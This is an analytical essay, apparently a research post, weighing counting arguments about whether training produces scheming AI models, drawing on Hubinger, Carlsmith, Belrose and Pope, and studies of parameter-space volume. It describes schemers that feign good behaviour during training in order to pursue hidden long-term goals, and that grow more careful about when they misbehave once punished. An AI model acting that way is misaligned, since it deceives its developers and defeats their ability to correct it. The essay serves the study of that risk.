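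In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one person suggested how a random goal could arise without anyone choosing a distribution over goals. A program could contain the words "the goal is" and then read whatever happened to be in the computer's memory. This program would be shorter than one that names helpfulness, so a measure that favours short programs would give it more weight, and its goal would be random garbage. The suggestion shows how counting goals and favouring simplicity can both lead to a random goal. But it assumes that the program has a separate slot for a goal, which Belrose and Pope dispute.

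### The AIXI argument of 2026

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is much closer to the picture of an engine with a slot for a goal. In a forum discussion in May 2026, one participant imagined filling that slot with a random value function, encoded as a string of bits whose probability depended on its length. The other participant had mentioned an AI that wants to spend all its time building anime catgirls. The first offered to bet at 999,999 to 1 that the random AIXI wouldn't want that, because making that goal likely would require putting a lot of information about catgirls into the probabilities. The same reasoning applied to friendly goals.

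The other participant replied that no way of encoding value functions is privileged, so the question has no definite answer, but admitted that some encodings look stranger than others and agreed with the general point. The first participant then argued that uncertainty about the encoding doesn't help much, because friendly goals are rare in almost all encodings unless someone deliberately adds very specific information. The other participant answered that this is itself a counting argument, this time over encodings, and would need a measure over them to work.

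I think the first participant has the better case about AIXI. We can always invent a language in which "be good to people" takes three bits, but nobody would choose it unless they already wanted that answer. I find the other side more convincing on what follows from this. They drew an analogy with DNA, where perhaps only a tiny fraction of the sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs quite often.

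They also disagreed about whether to assign a probability at all. The first participant asked whether the other would accept a bet that paid a billion dollars if superintelligence didn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it did. Anyone who accepts would reveal something about the probability they assign. The other conceded this, but said they would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds because they didn't trust their estimates that far.

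The first participant also gave some estimates, which they said were just the first numbers that came to mind. A random neural network that happened to be superintelligent might have a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. Starting from a network pretrained on existing data might raise that to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. If these estimates are even roughly right, what we know about the training matters far more than the random draw, even to someone who thinks almost all random goals are bad.

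## Counting the networks that pass training

Companies only use networks that do well on the training tasks, so a more realistic version of the argument counts only those networks. Its defenders say that most of these networks would still have bad goals, because a bad goal needn't lower a network's score. For example, a schemer, which is a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, can score as well as an honest model.

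### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger made this argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He calls scheming "deceptive alignment" and distinguishes it from ordinary dishonesty. For example, a language model that has often seen people make a certain programming mistake may repeat it, even if in some sense it is able to write the correct code. That model has no plan, whereas a schemer does well so that it can survive training and do something else afterwards.

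If an honest model and a schemer would both behave perfectly in training, we can't tell which one we have by watching its behaviour there. Which one we get depends on the training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Hubinger gives the example of a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. The training data doesn't favour going by colour or by shape, but he reports that when the colours are swapped, the network always goes by colour.

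He assumes that the training tasks are so varied that a model has to understand fully what its developers want in order to do well. He then compares three kinds of model that pass, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible:

- Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he has the same values as God. The matching model has the developers' aims built in.
- Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it to find out. The matching model has a pointer to the developers' aims and learns the details.
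- Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but he follows the Bible because he doesn't want to go to hell. The matching model is a schemer.

Hubinger counts one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. He counts several Luthers, because a Luther needs a Bible to follow and several copies would do equally well. He counts a huge number of Pascals, because a person who fears hell will behave whatever else he cares about.

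He also compares the lengths of their goals, since all three models need much the same knowledge and planner. Christ's goal has to spell out everything the developers want, and Luther's has to point to it correctly. Pascal's can be the shortest long-term goal available, such as having as many paperclips as possible. Pascal's advantage grows as the developers' aims get more complicated.

Pascals are slower, because they have to work out that behaving well serves their real goal. Hubinger doesn't expect this to protect us, because he thinks favouring fast models would make them worse at everything else. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. But smaller networks have fewer parameters and also do less computation, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the worse results.

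### When the order of learning matters

The count assumes that training leads to the same result whatever the network learns first. Hubinger finds evidence on both sides. Copies of a language model given the same further training can perform very differently on new tasks. On the other hand, a network learning arithmetic may seem to make no progress for a long time and then settle on exactly the right method. He leans slightly towards the view that order doesn't matter, but he also gives a separate argument that involves no counting, in case it does.

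Suppose a model starts with rough aims that correlate with high reward, such as moving to the right in a game where the coins are usually on the right. Later it learns that it is in training and what its trainers want, but its aims don't fully reflect what it has learned. Training can then improve its score in several ways.

Training could keep correcting the aims until they are perfect. Each correction helps less than the one before, so Hubinger doubts that the aims would be perfect before the model understood its situation. Training could also replace the aims with a pointer to what the trainers want, but the pointer may be wrong, as when a duckling follows a person because it saw the person first. Or training could extend the aims into the distant future. A model that wants coins forever has a reason to do whatever its trainers reward now, so that it is still around to collect coins later.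 Hubinger thinks this third route is the shortest, and once training has taken it, changing the goal would no longer improve the score.

Carlsmith takes a similar story seriously, but he asks why a scheming goal should be the easiest to reach when the model also has the concepts for all the other goals. He also notes that extending a goal is a small change only if the model has a separate part that stores its goals.

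Hubinger concludes that schemers are the default whether or not order matters, though he doesn't know how many bits "underwater" we are. Ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one against an honest model, and he thinks a fairly simple fix might overcome that. Ten thousand bits would mean odds of about 10³⁰¹⁰ to one. He calls the talk a simplified story and expects real models to be messy. He also guesses that models trained only to predict text won't be schemers, because prediction is a simple objective.

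### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

In a 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith set out the count as a list of premises. He uses "episode" for the period over which training rewards or punishes a model for the results of its actions. The strict counting argument goes like this:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. If the trainers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
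2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, provided they extend beyond the episode. It might want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.
3. So, in this sense, more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

The second premise holds only if scheming is a good strategy. A schemer would have no reason to pretend to cooperate if training would change its goal however well it behaved, or if it would never get a chance to act on that goal.

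Carlsmith doesn't rely on the step from 3 to 4, because training may favour one class of model over another. A city might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant. The argument that Carlsmith does give weight to is the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward.
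2. So, unless we have some further reason to think that training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

He admits that this is "not especially principled". It is also hard to refute, since "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%. But it is a much weaker claim than the strict version, and someone could accept it while thinking schemers are unlikely.

Carlsmith is less persuaded by the argument from length. Every model that passes training already understands what the trainers want, so an honest goal only has to point at that knowledge. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, pointing at the right one takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. If a schemer uses 10 of its 10,000 consecutive computation steps to decide to behave, it loses 0.1% of its thinking time. Carlsmith guesses that the lost time matters more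 than the parameters a schemer saves, though he calls this a toy calculation.

Fifty parameters are trivial if all that matters is how much of the network is left for earning reward. But under the universal prior, 50 extra bits would make a model about a quadrillion times less likely. Carlsmith's guess therefore depends on training not working like that prior.

### The addition parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function from inputs to outputs, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

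People used to worry that most networks that fit their training data would do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope mention a popular 2006 textbook that uses curves to illustrate the problem. A formula with enough adjustable terms can produce infinitely many curves that pass exactly through a given set of dots, and almost all of them are terrible at predicting where the next dot will be.

Their main example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits.

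1. There are 10,000 choices for each number, which makes 100,000,000 possible problems.
2. The answers run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers to each problem.
3. A function assigns one answer to every problem, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 functions. That number has about 430 million digits.
4. The training set had 992 problems. A function that gets them all right can still give any answer to the other 99,999,008, which leaves about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions.

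A function picked at random from those that remain, with equal chances for each, will get about one new problem in 19,999 right, or roughly 5,000 out of nearly 100 million. The share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but a standard approximation puts it at around 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million. Trained networks do generalise to new addition problems, which we would never see if training were equally likely to pick any function that fits.

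Writing down one of these functions takes about 179 megabytes, so a small network couldn't represent most of them. But this limit doesn't explain why the count mispredicts what training produces. Researchers have deliberately made networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, so training could reach such networks, but it usually doesn't.

The parody refutes the inference from "most functions that pass training have this property" to "training will probably produce a network with this property", but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on problems they held back, but a schemer would pass that test too. Carlsmith asks what training is supposed to favour that would exclude both overfitted networks and schemers. If training favours networks that behave consistently on old and new examples, a schemer may qualify,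 since it pursues staples both during training and afterwards.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, and the parody alone can't support an estimate that low. They also argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle clues suggest that it could escape. They add that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. These arguments are better than the parody because they are about training, but they don't justify 0.1% either. Ordinary competence also requires big reactions to small changes, such as the word "not" in an instruction, and a model that reasons in writing can build a long chain of reasoning from many short steps.

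They also parody the argument from length, less successfully. They say a network could fit the training data and give the same answer to everything else, which would be simpler than handling new cases properly. But such a network still has to tell the training examples apart from other inputs and answer them correctly. A list of 992 sums with their answers is much longer than a rule for adding, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't predict overfitting here.

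### Three answers about one chord

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, and Bertrand's paradox shows why. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. Someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- We could choose the ends at random. Put one end at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer than a side if the other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
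- We could choose a random distance from the centre, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius at that point. It is longer than a side if the distance is less than 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
- We could choose a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner circle of radius 1/2. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

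Each method treats something evenly, and "at random" doesn't specify which method to use. If someone throws long straws from far away onto a circle on the floor, the answer calculated from the straws that cross it will be close to 1/2. We couldn't have worked this out from the word "random" alone, because it depends on how the straws are thrown.

The forum post that began the May 2026 argument about a random AIXI applies this to AI goals. When we spread probability evenly over goals, we reduce a complicated system to one feature, much as we do when we spread it evenly over the midpoints of chords. The post compares this to the Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Its author thinks we should argue about the process that selects AIs, because that process determines which distribution is accurate.

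One commenter complained that this would rule out any reasoning about new situations. The author replied with a weaker claim, that probability theory doesn't give us a starting point and that counting goals is a poor way to choose one. Another participant compared a counting argument to a growing mole with blurred edges, which is worrying even before a doctor examines it. The author agreed that counts are some evidence, but said they become weaker the further they are from how developers train AIs. The mole is worrying because doctors know how similar moles turned out. Counting functions has a track record too, and in the addition example its prediction was completely wrong.

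### Functions, programs and parameters

Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said his own arguments had always been about the different ways to implement them. He gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. There are endless ways to memorise the points and do something else in between, but there are also many ways to learn the line. Many different programs draw the same line, and we can also add useless bits to the simplest one without changing what it does.

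A commenter made the same point with a network that can hold one megabyte, or about eight million bits. Suppose memorising the training data takes half of this. The other four million bits can be anything, so the memoriser has 2 to the power of 4,000,000 versions. If a program that follows the real rule needs only 8,000 bits, it leaves 7,992,000 free and so has 2 to the power of 7,992,000 versions. The rule is a single function, but it has far more versions than the memoriser. The imitator in the 20-bit example had more strings than its rivals for the same reason.

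This is a good reply to the parody. People who count programs don't have to predict overfitting, and Belrose and Pope can't refute them by pointing to networks that add correctly.

But it creates a problem for Hubinger's own count. Turner asked how there could be only one Christ if Hubinger was counting parameter settings. We can swap two neurons in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections, and the network will do exactly what it did before. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore allows an astronomical number of equivalent settings. Hubinger answered that the talk was explaining the argument at a very high level. The swaps don't settle whether Christs or Pascals are more common, because they multiply both alike. That depends on how many parameters each kind of model leaves free, which we can only partly work out from the number of goals a Pascal could have.

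Turner's stronger objection was that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do the count. Hubinger himself had said that he was happy to count over a network's actual parameters, but that we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively. In practice he uses a simpler measure that he can reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs.

Nobody has real numbers for a large network, but as an invented example, suppose a schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter than an honest model's and its extra reasoning needs 30 bits of machinery. The schemer then has about a thousandth (2⁻¹⁰) of the honest model's weight. If it can instead reuse planning machinery that every model needs anyway, it doesn't need the extra 30 bits, and it has about a million (2²⁰) times the honest model's weight. Hubinger expects something like this, because he thinks the schemer works out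 how to behave as it runs and doesn't have to store the answer in its parameters. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning could add to a model's complexity as well as its running time.

Turner is therefore right that the count doesn't support a forecast yet, but that doesn't show that a completed count would favour honest models.

Other defenders called the parody a straw man. They said earlier versions of the argument were stated in terms of "bits" and "complexity", so they couldn't have been about functions. One of these defenders also thought Hubinger's presentation was sloppy. The critics reasonably asked why it would matter that there were more Pascals unless Hubinger was treating the different goals as roughly equally likely.

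Belrose added that if we weight parameter settings by how likely developers are to start training from them, we no longer need the principle of indifference, so she wouldn't call this a counting argument. These weights give us a better measure, because developers do start training from randomly chosen parameters.

### How much weight should ignorance get?

Carlsmith replied that the parody doesn't undermine the hazy argument. Suppose Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that he ate out on Saturday, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Then we learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Carlsmith doesn't see why this should change our minds much about the restaurant. Similarly, he thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting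 seriously before anyone had evidence, and that the fact that it didn't happen doesn't make scheming very unlikely.

He also asked his critics about a murder in a town of 1,000 people. If we know nothing else, it seems sensible to assign each resident a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer, although nobody designed the town to work like a fair die. Belrose and Pope had argued that indifference gives the right answer for dice only because people make dice to be fair, so they need to explain why it also seems sensible for the town.

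This is a fair challenge, but we know more about the town than it seems. Residents are separate people, most of whom could have committed the crime, so it is natural to count them one by one. The number of restaurants is also informative, because a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants presumably has a lot of people who eat in them. The number of possible long-term goals gives us no similar information about training. Splitting "wants staples" into a million goals by size of staple doesn't make training more likely to produce a network that wants staples.

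Carlsmith successfully defends giving scheming some weight, against anyone who thinks the parody reduces it to nearly zero. But his reply doesn't show that the weight should grow with the number of scheming goals. He himself says that if we have real evidence about what training favours, we should use it and pay less attention to counts.

Another reply was that overfitting used to be a real problem. One commenter expected that many early networks had overfit, and that researchers then found training methods that work. If so, we can't use today's networks to show that the worry was foolish, because they were trained after people had fixed the problem. Nobody has done the same work on scheming, and we may not get as many attempts.

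This is somewhat persuasive. Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, which is the opposite of what counting functions would predict. They add in a footnote that this is true with a particular recipe for adjusting the starting parameters and the size of the training steps to the width of the network, but somebody had to find that recipe. Another critic, objecting to their claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards what humans want, argued that people have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise, and that when it goes wrong they collect more varied data and try again.

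However, the reply doesn't strengthen the case for counting functions. Good methods can't explain how a process that picks evenly from 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions would ever find addition, so even the early networks can't have come from such a process. The history does suggest that a helpful bias may need a lot of human adjustment before it gives us what we want. The people making the adjustments could see when a network had overfitted, but they would find it much harder to see that it was scheming.

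### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment from the early 2020s gives a simpler example of a goal that training leaves open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to go for the coin. This made no difference in training, because both habits led to the same place and the same reward.

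The researchers then put the coin in random positions in some of the training levels. According to a reviewer in a later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doing this in only a couple of percent of the levels fixed the problem.

The first result supports the pessimists, since the developers wanted one thing and got another that fitted the data equally well. The second result is hard to explain by simply counting the rules that fit. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, such as going for the coin only when the level resembles one from training. The reviewer points out that it wasn't obvious in advance that the agent would learn to look for the coin rather than follow one of these rules. A small amount of varied data was enough because the strange rules seem to be more complicated, and training apparently isn't equally likely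 to produce every rule that fits.

Hubinger discusses the same experiment and agrees that moving the coin fixes the problem. But he thinks the method stops working once a model understands what its trainers are doing. A Pascal that wants paperclips will fetch the coin wherever they put it, so no position of the coin will reveal its goal. If the trainers catch it misbehaving and punish it, Hubinger expects it to become more careful about when it misbehaves, because that is a smaller change than giving it new goals.

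So CoinRun provides little evidence for or against schemers. Steven Byrnes, who defends a version of the counting argument in the same discussion, says this kind of scheming is far beyond CoinRun agents. He also accepts that if scheming by a model that understands its situation isn't a real possibility for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. He thinks counts are evidence against a network being able to deceive people and plan far ahead, since most networks can't do either. But in his view, asking about a very powerful AI assumes that training has already produced those abilities, so their rarity is no longer evidence against them. He is right about the abilities, but his argument doesn't establish which goals come with them.

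People still make this argument. According to the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI would steer towards something other than what its developers trained it for because "there are many ways to perform well in training." In the same discussion, a defender of this view said that the ways of generalising he doesn't want vastly outweigh the ones he does, even when weighted by any reasonable guess about what networks favour.

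The reviewer asked why the counting argument doesn't also rule out image recognition, speech synthesis and helpful assistants. Assistants can follow instructions in other languages even when the examples they learned from were in English. Many other ways of generalising would have fitted those examples, including ignoring every request in French. A defender of the argument has to explain why goals differ from these skills. Hubinger's explanation is that a schemer does as well in training as an honest model, so its developers have no errors to correct. If that is the reason, the argument depends on whether training can produce a schemer, and we can't learn that by counting the goals a schemer might have.

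## Measuring what fills a network's parameter space

Hubinger said he would happily count over a network's actual parameters if anyone understood them well enough. For small networks, researchers have started to measure how much of parameter space each behaviour fills, and whether training tends to produce the behaviours that fill the most.

A behaviour can fill a lot of a network's parameter space because many parameter settings produce it. Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number called the bias, and outputs yes if the total is above zero and no otherwise. If the two weights and the bias can each be +1 or −1, there are eight settings. Three make the neuron always output no, one makes it always output yes, and the other four each give a different rule, such as "yes only if both inputs are 1". If we set each parameter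 by tossing a coin, we get the neuron that always outputs no 3/8 of the time, and each of the other five behaviours 1/8 of the time. No setting produces the remaining ten of the sixteen conceivable behaviours.

In larger networks, far more parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Suppose every weight can be −1, 0 or +1. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all 0 contributes nothing, so if it has 100 incoming weights, they can take any of 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) combinations without changing what the network does. Behaviours that need only a few neurons let the incoming weights of many others vary like this, so choosing parameters uniformly at random produces these behaviours far more often than ones that need many neurons.

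Most real networks have continuous weights, which have no chance of being exactly 0 in a random draw. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for a large network drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could also explain the data, the large network can copy it in a huge number of ways, with every weight free to vary slightly. Given enough examples, these near-copies take up far more space than the settings that fit the data but fail on other inputs. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the error is proportional to the product of both networks' widths and depths, divided by the number of examples. Doubling the large network's width roughly quadruples its parameters but only doubles the bound. The theorem also covers wrong labels, but if a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong, the bound grows with that fraction times the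 width, so it may guarantee nothing for a wide network.

### The volume hypothesis

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, call the rule that takes each setting to its behaviour the parameter-function map. If we draw the parameters from the distribution that developers use to start training, usually uniform or bell-shaped, each behaviour f has some probability P(f). We then throw away every network that gets a training example wrong. For a behaviour that fits the whole training set S, this leaves

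**P(f given S) = P(f) / P(S)**

where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits S. Behaviours that don't fit get zero. Statisticians call the result a Bayesian posterior. With the single neuron, suppose the only training example is that two zeros should give no. Four settings fit, and three of them always answer no, so that behaviour now has a probability of 3/4.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, among networks that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more of parameter space than those that don't, and that training finds them mainly for this reason. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contrasts this with the conventional view that networks generalize because of gradient descent.

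Belrose, one of the critics of the counting arguments, has also worked on this hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state its strongest form, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. If we measure fit by the training loss (a score for how wrong the network's answers are) rather than pass or fail, a setting's posterior density is proportional to its starting density times e^(−loss). Two settings with the same starting density and loss would then be equally likely results, whatever path training took.

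Scherlis and Belrose think that gradient descent probably doesn't spread out evenly within a low-loss region in real networks, because it settles much faster in directions where the loss rises steeply than in directions where it is nearly flat. Adding the right kind of noise would make it sample correctly in principle, but this would take unrealistically long.

They find weaker versions more plausible. For two regions A and B of parameter space, both with low training loss,

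**P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)**

Here, a region's volume is its probability under the starting distribution, and its density is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of the points in it. If region A has 1,000 times the volume of region B, but B has ten times the density of A, training ends in A 100 times as often as in B. Under the strong hypothesis, regions with the same loss have the same density, so their density ratio is 1. A weaker hypothesis is that the density ratio differs from 1, but by less than the volume ratio does.

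### One chance in ten to the 360 million

To estimate a volume, Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They move in a random direction through parameter space until the network's predictions differ from the anchor's by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They measure this difference with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks give to the possible answers. They repeat the process in a hundred or more directions and combine the distances into an estimate of the anchor's local volume, meaning the probability that a draw from the starting distribution lands in this neighbourhood.

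Volume is hard to estimate because it depends on distance raised to the power of the number of parameters. In Scherlis and Belrose's smallest network, which has 4,810 parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much volume. Almost all the volume therefore lies in a few unusually long directions, and a random sample will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose say that the simple estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling more often in directions where the behaviour seems to change slowly, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. The result may still be far too low, but it is very unlikely to be much too high, since the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ.

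For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that a random draw of parameters would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is like correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row, or correctly guessing nearly 12 decimal digits for each of the model's 31 million parameters.

This estimate is for the behaviour of one model, not the probability that a random network would be a competent language model. The neighbourhood contains only networks that make almost the same predictions as this one and can be reached from it in a straight line. To get the wider probability, we would have to add up the volumes of the neighbourhoods around all competent models. Reordering neurons wouldn't add much by itself, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings, which would take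 only 2,567 off an exponent of 360 million. But nobody knows how many competent language models with different behaviour there are.

The tiny probability also doesn't mean that the model was hard to get, because its developers drew only the starting parameters at random and training then adjusted them. The local volume fell sharply early in training and then more smoothly, as we should expect if a network needs more exact parameters as it learns more.

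### Networks trained to fail

The volume hypothesis is meant to explain why training finds networks that do well on new data, when other networks fit the training data but do badly on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, showed that networks that fail in this way are easy to make. They "poisoned" networks by rewarding correct answers on the training set and wrong answers on a second set of examples from the same source. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both got 100% of the training images right, but the ordinary network got 97.1% of the test images right and the poisoned one got 28.2%.

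On a simpler problem, they applied the poison starting from regular points in an ordinary training run. Each time they found a bad solution nearby, although ordinary training avoided all of them.

Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. A poisoned network draws the boundaries between its categories very close to the training examples, so a slight change to the parameters puts some of the examples on the wrong side. The region of low loss around it is therefore narrow, and in many dimensions a small difference in width makes a huge difference in volume. In one of their networks, which had 269,722 parameters, a region 10% narrower in every direction would have a volume about 12,000 orders of magnitude smaller. For the house numbers, they estimated that the regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

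Scherlis and Belrose found the same pattern in an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training, apparently because the poison held back its learning. After about 30,000 steps, its volume fell below the ordinary network's, at about the time its results on new images got much worse. They could detect the difference using only training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope such methods will eventually help detect scheming.

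That would be very useful, but a poisoned network may be a poor model of a schemer. It has to misclassify many individual images that an ordinary network would get right, which probably takes up many of its parameters. If Hubinger is right that a schemer can work out how to behave as it runs, its local volume might be no smaller than an honest model's.

### Guessing instead of training

A more direct test of the volume hypothesis is to sample random networks that fit the training data and test them on new data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this for a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, with 10,000 training images. They treated networks that gave the same answers to 100 test images as the same, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. If each set were equally likely, a network would typically get about half the images wrong, and only about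 one network in 10²⁵ would make three mistakes or fewer.

They trained a million networks and also drew a million samples from an approximation of the posterior that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They used the approximation because random sampling has almost no chance of finding a network that fits 10,000 images. The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the samples 1.61%. In both cases, the same few tens of answer sets made up 90% of the total probability.

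Chiang and colleagues used real networks. They drew parameters at random until a network got every training example right, a method they called "guess and check". It is slow, because a network choosing at random between two answers would get 16 examples right about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 right about once in four billion. They found that, with very few training examples, guessed networks did about as well on test data as trained ones.

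Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of starting parameters. Chiang and colleagues had started training from values spread evenly between −1 and 1, which make a network's outputs large. Once such a network gets every training example right, its loss is close to zero, so training almost stops while the boundaries between classes are still too near the examples. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, training from these values gave 83.6% test accuracy, and guessing parameters gave 82.8%. With standard starting values, training reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same.

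The training sets contained at most 32 handwritten digits or 24 colour photographs. Widening the networks improved those trained by gradient descent but not those found by random guessing, so the improvement came from gradient descent. Extra layers made guessed networks worse and didn't help trained ones. Further training improved nearly all the networks that already fitted the data by luck. These results are good evidence against the volume hypothesis, at least for very small training sets.

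Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, changed the distribution over behaviours to see how this affected learning. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs, which allows 128 input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible lists of answers to them. They estimated each list's complexity by how well it compressed. The number of possible lists roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, but under ordinary starting parameters, the probability of any one list about halves. The two effects nearly cancel, so simple lists come up often even though complex ones vastly outnumber them.

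They then spread the starting parameters out more widely, which weakens the preference for simple lists. The simplest lists were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average list, but this no longer made up for how many more complex lists there are. When the right answers followed a simple pattern, these networks, trained on half of the questions, did much worse on the other half than the ordinary networks did. A learner that picked evenly from all the lists that fitted the training answers did no better than chance. When the right answers were very complex, even the ordinary networks did badly.

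The probabilities in this experiment fall roughly as they would under the universal prior, which bears on Belrose's doubt that a network's preference for simple functions has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. However, the experiment estimates complexity by compressing a list of 128 answers, which is a crude substitute for finding the shortest program.

Physicists have other ways to measure volumes that are too small to find by guessing. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used one on a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among the kinds of parameter settings that made no training errors, those that filled the most space had very high test accuracy. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks’ generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered several tasks and found that the most common kinds of low-loss network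 generally did better than those found by gradient descent. The advantage was greater in narrower networks.

### Up to 600 examples

Peleg and Hein's results therefore count against the volume hypothesis, and those of Yang and colleagues support it. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein used very few training examples and Yang and colleagues used many. They tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten categories, using handwritten digits from MNIST and clothes from Fashion-MNIST.

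To make the problem manageable, they used networks whose parameters can only be +1 or −1. The base network had 75,958 parameters, a deeper one 76,282 and a wider one 151,862. The base network alone has 2 to the power of 75,958 settings, so they couldn't check them all. They estimated how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy with the Wang–Landau method, which works like this:

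1. Start by assuming that every combination has the same number of settings.
2. Flip a few parameters, typically between three and nine, and measure the new training and test accuracy.
3. If the new combination has a lower estimate than the old one, accept the change. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the old combination's estimate divided by the new one's.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a fixed factor, at first about 2.7.
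5. When the search has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and carry on, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

At first, the search keeps landing on common combinations. This raises their estimates, which makes the search less likely to revisit them and more likely to visit rare ones. Once it visits all combinations equally often, the estimates are in roughly the right proportions. The longest run took 645 hours, with several searches running in parallel for nearly a billion steps each.

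The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of networks found by random sampling or by training. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among networks that get every training image right. Gradient descent (GD) uses all the training images at each step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses small batches. The numbers in brackets are the leads of GD and SGD over random sampling, in percentage points.

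| Images | Examples | Network | Random | GD (lead) | SGD (lead) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 (30.2) | 55.9 (27.4) |
| | | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 (25.7) | 46.2 (16.7) |
| | | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 (28.6) | 58.0 (27.1) |
| | 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 (16.6) | 78.3 (11.7) |
| | | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 (8.3) | 77.0 (6.5) |
| | | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 (15.4) | 83.6 (14.9) |
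| | 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 (13.5) | 81.7 (6.7) |
| | | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 (12.6) | 80.0 (7.1) |
| | | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 (11.9) | 87.3 (10.2) |
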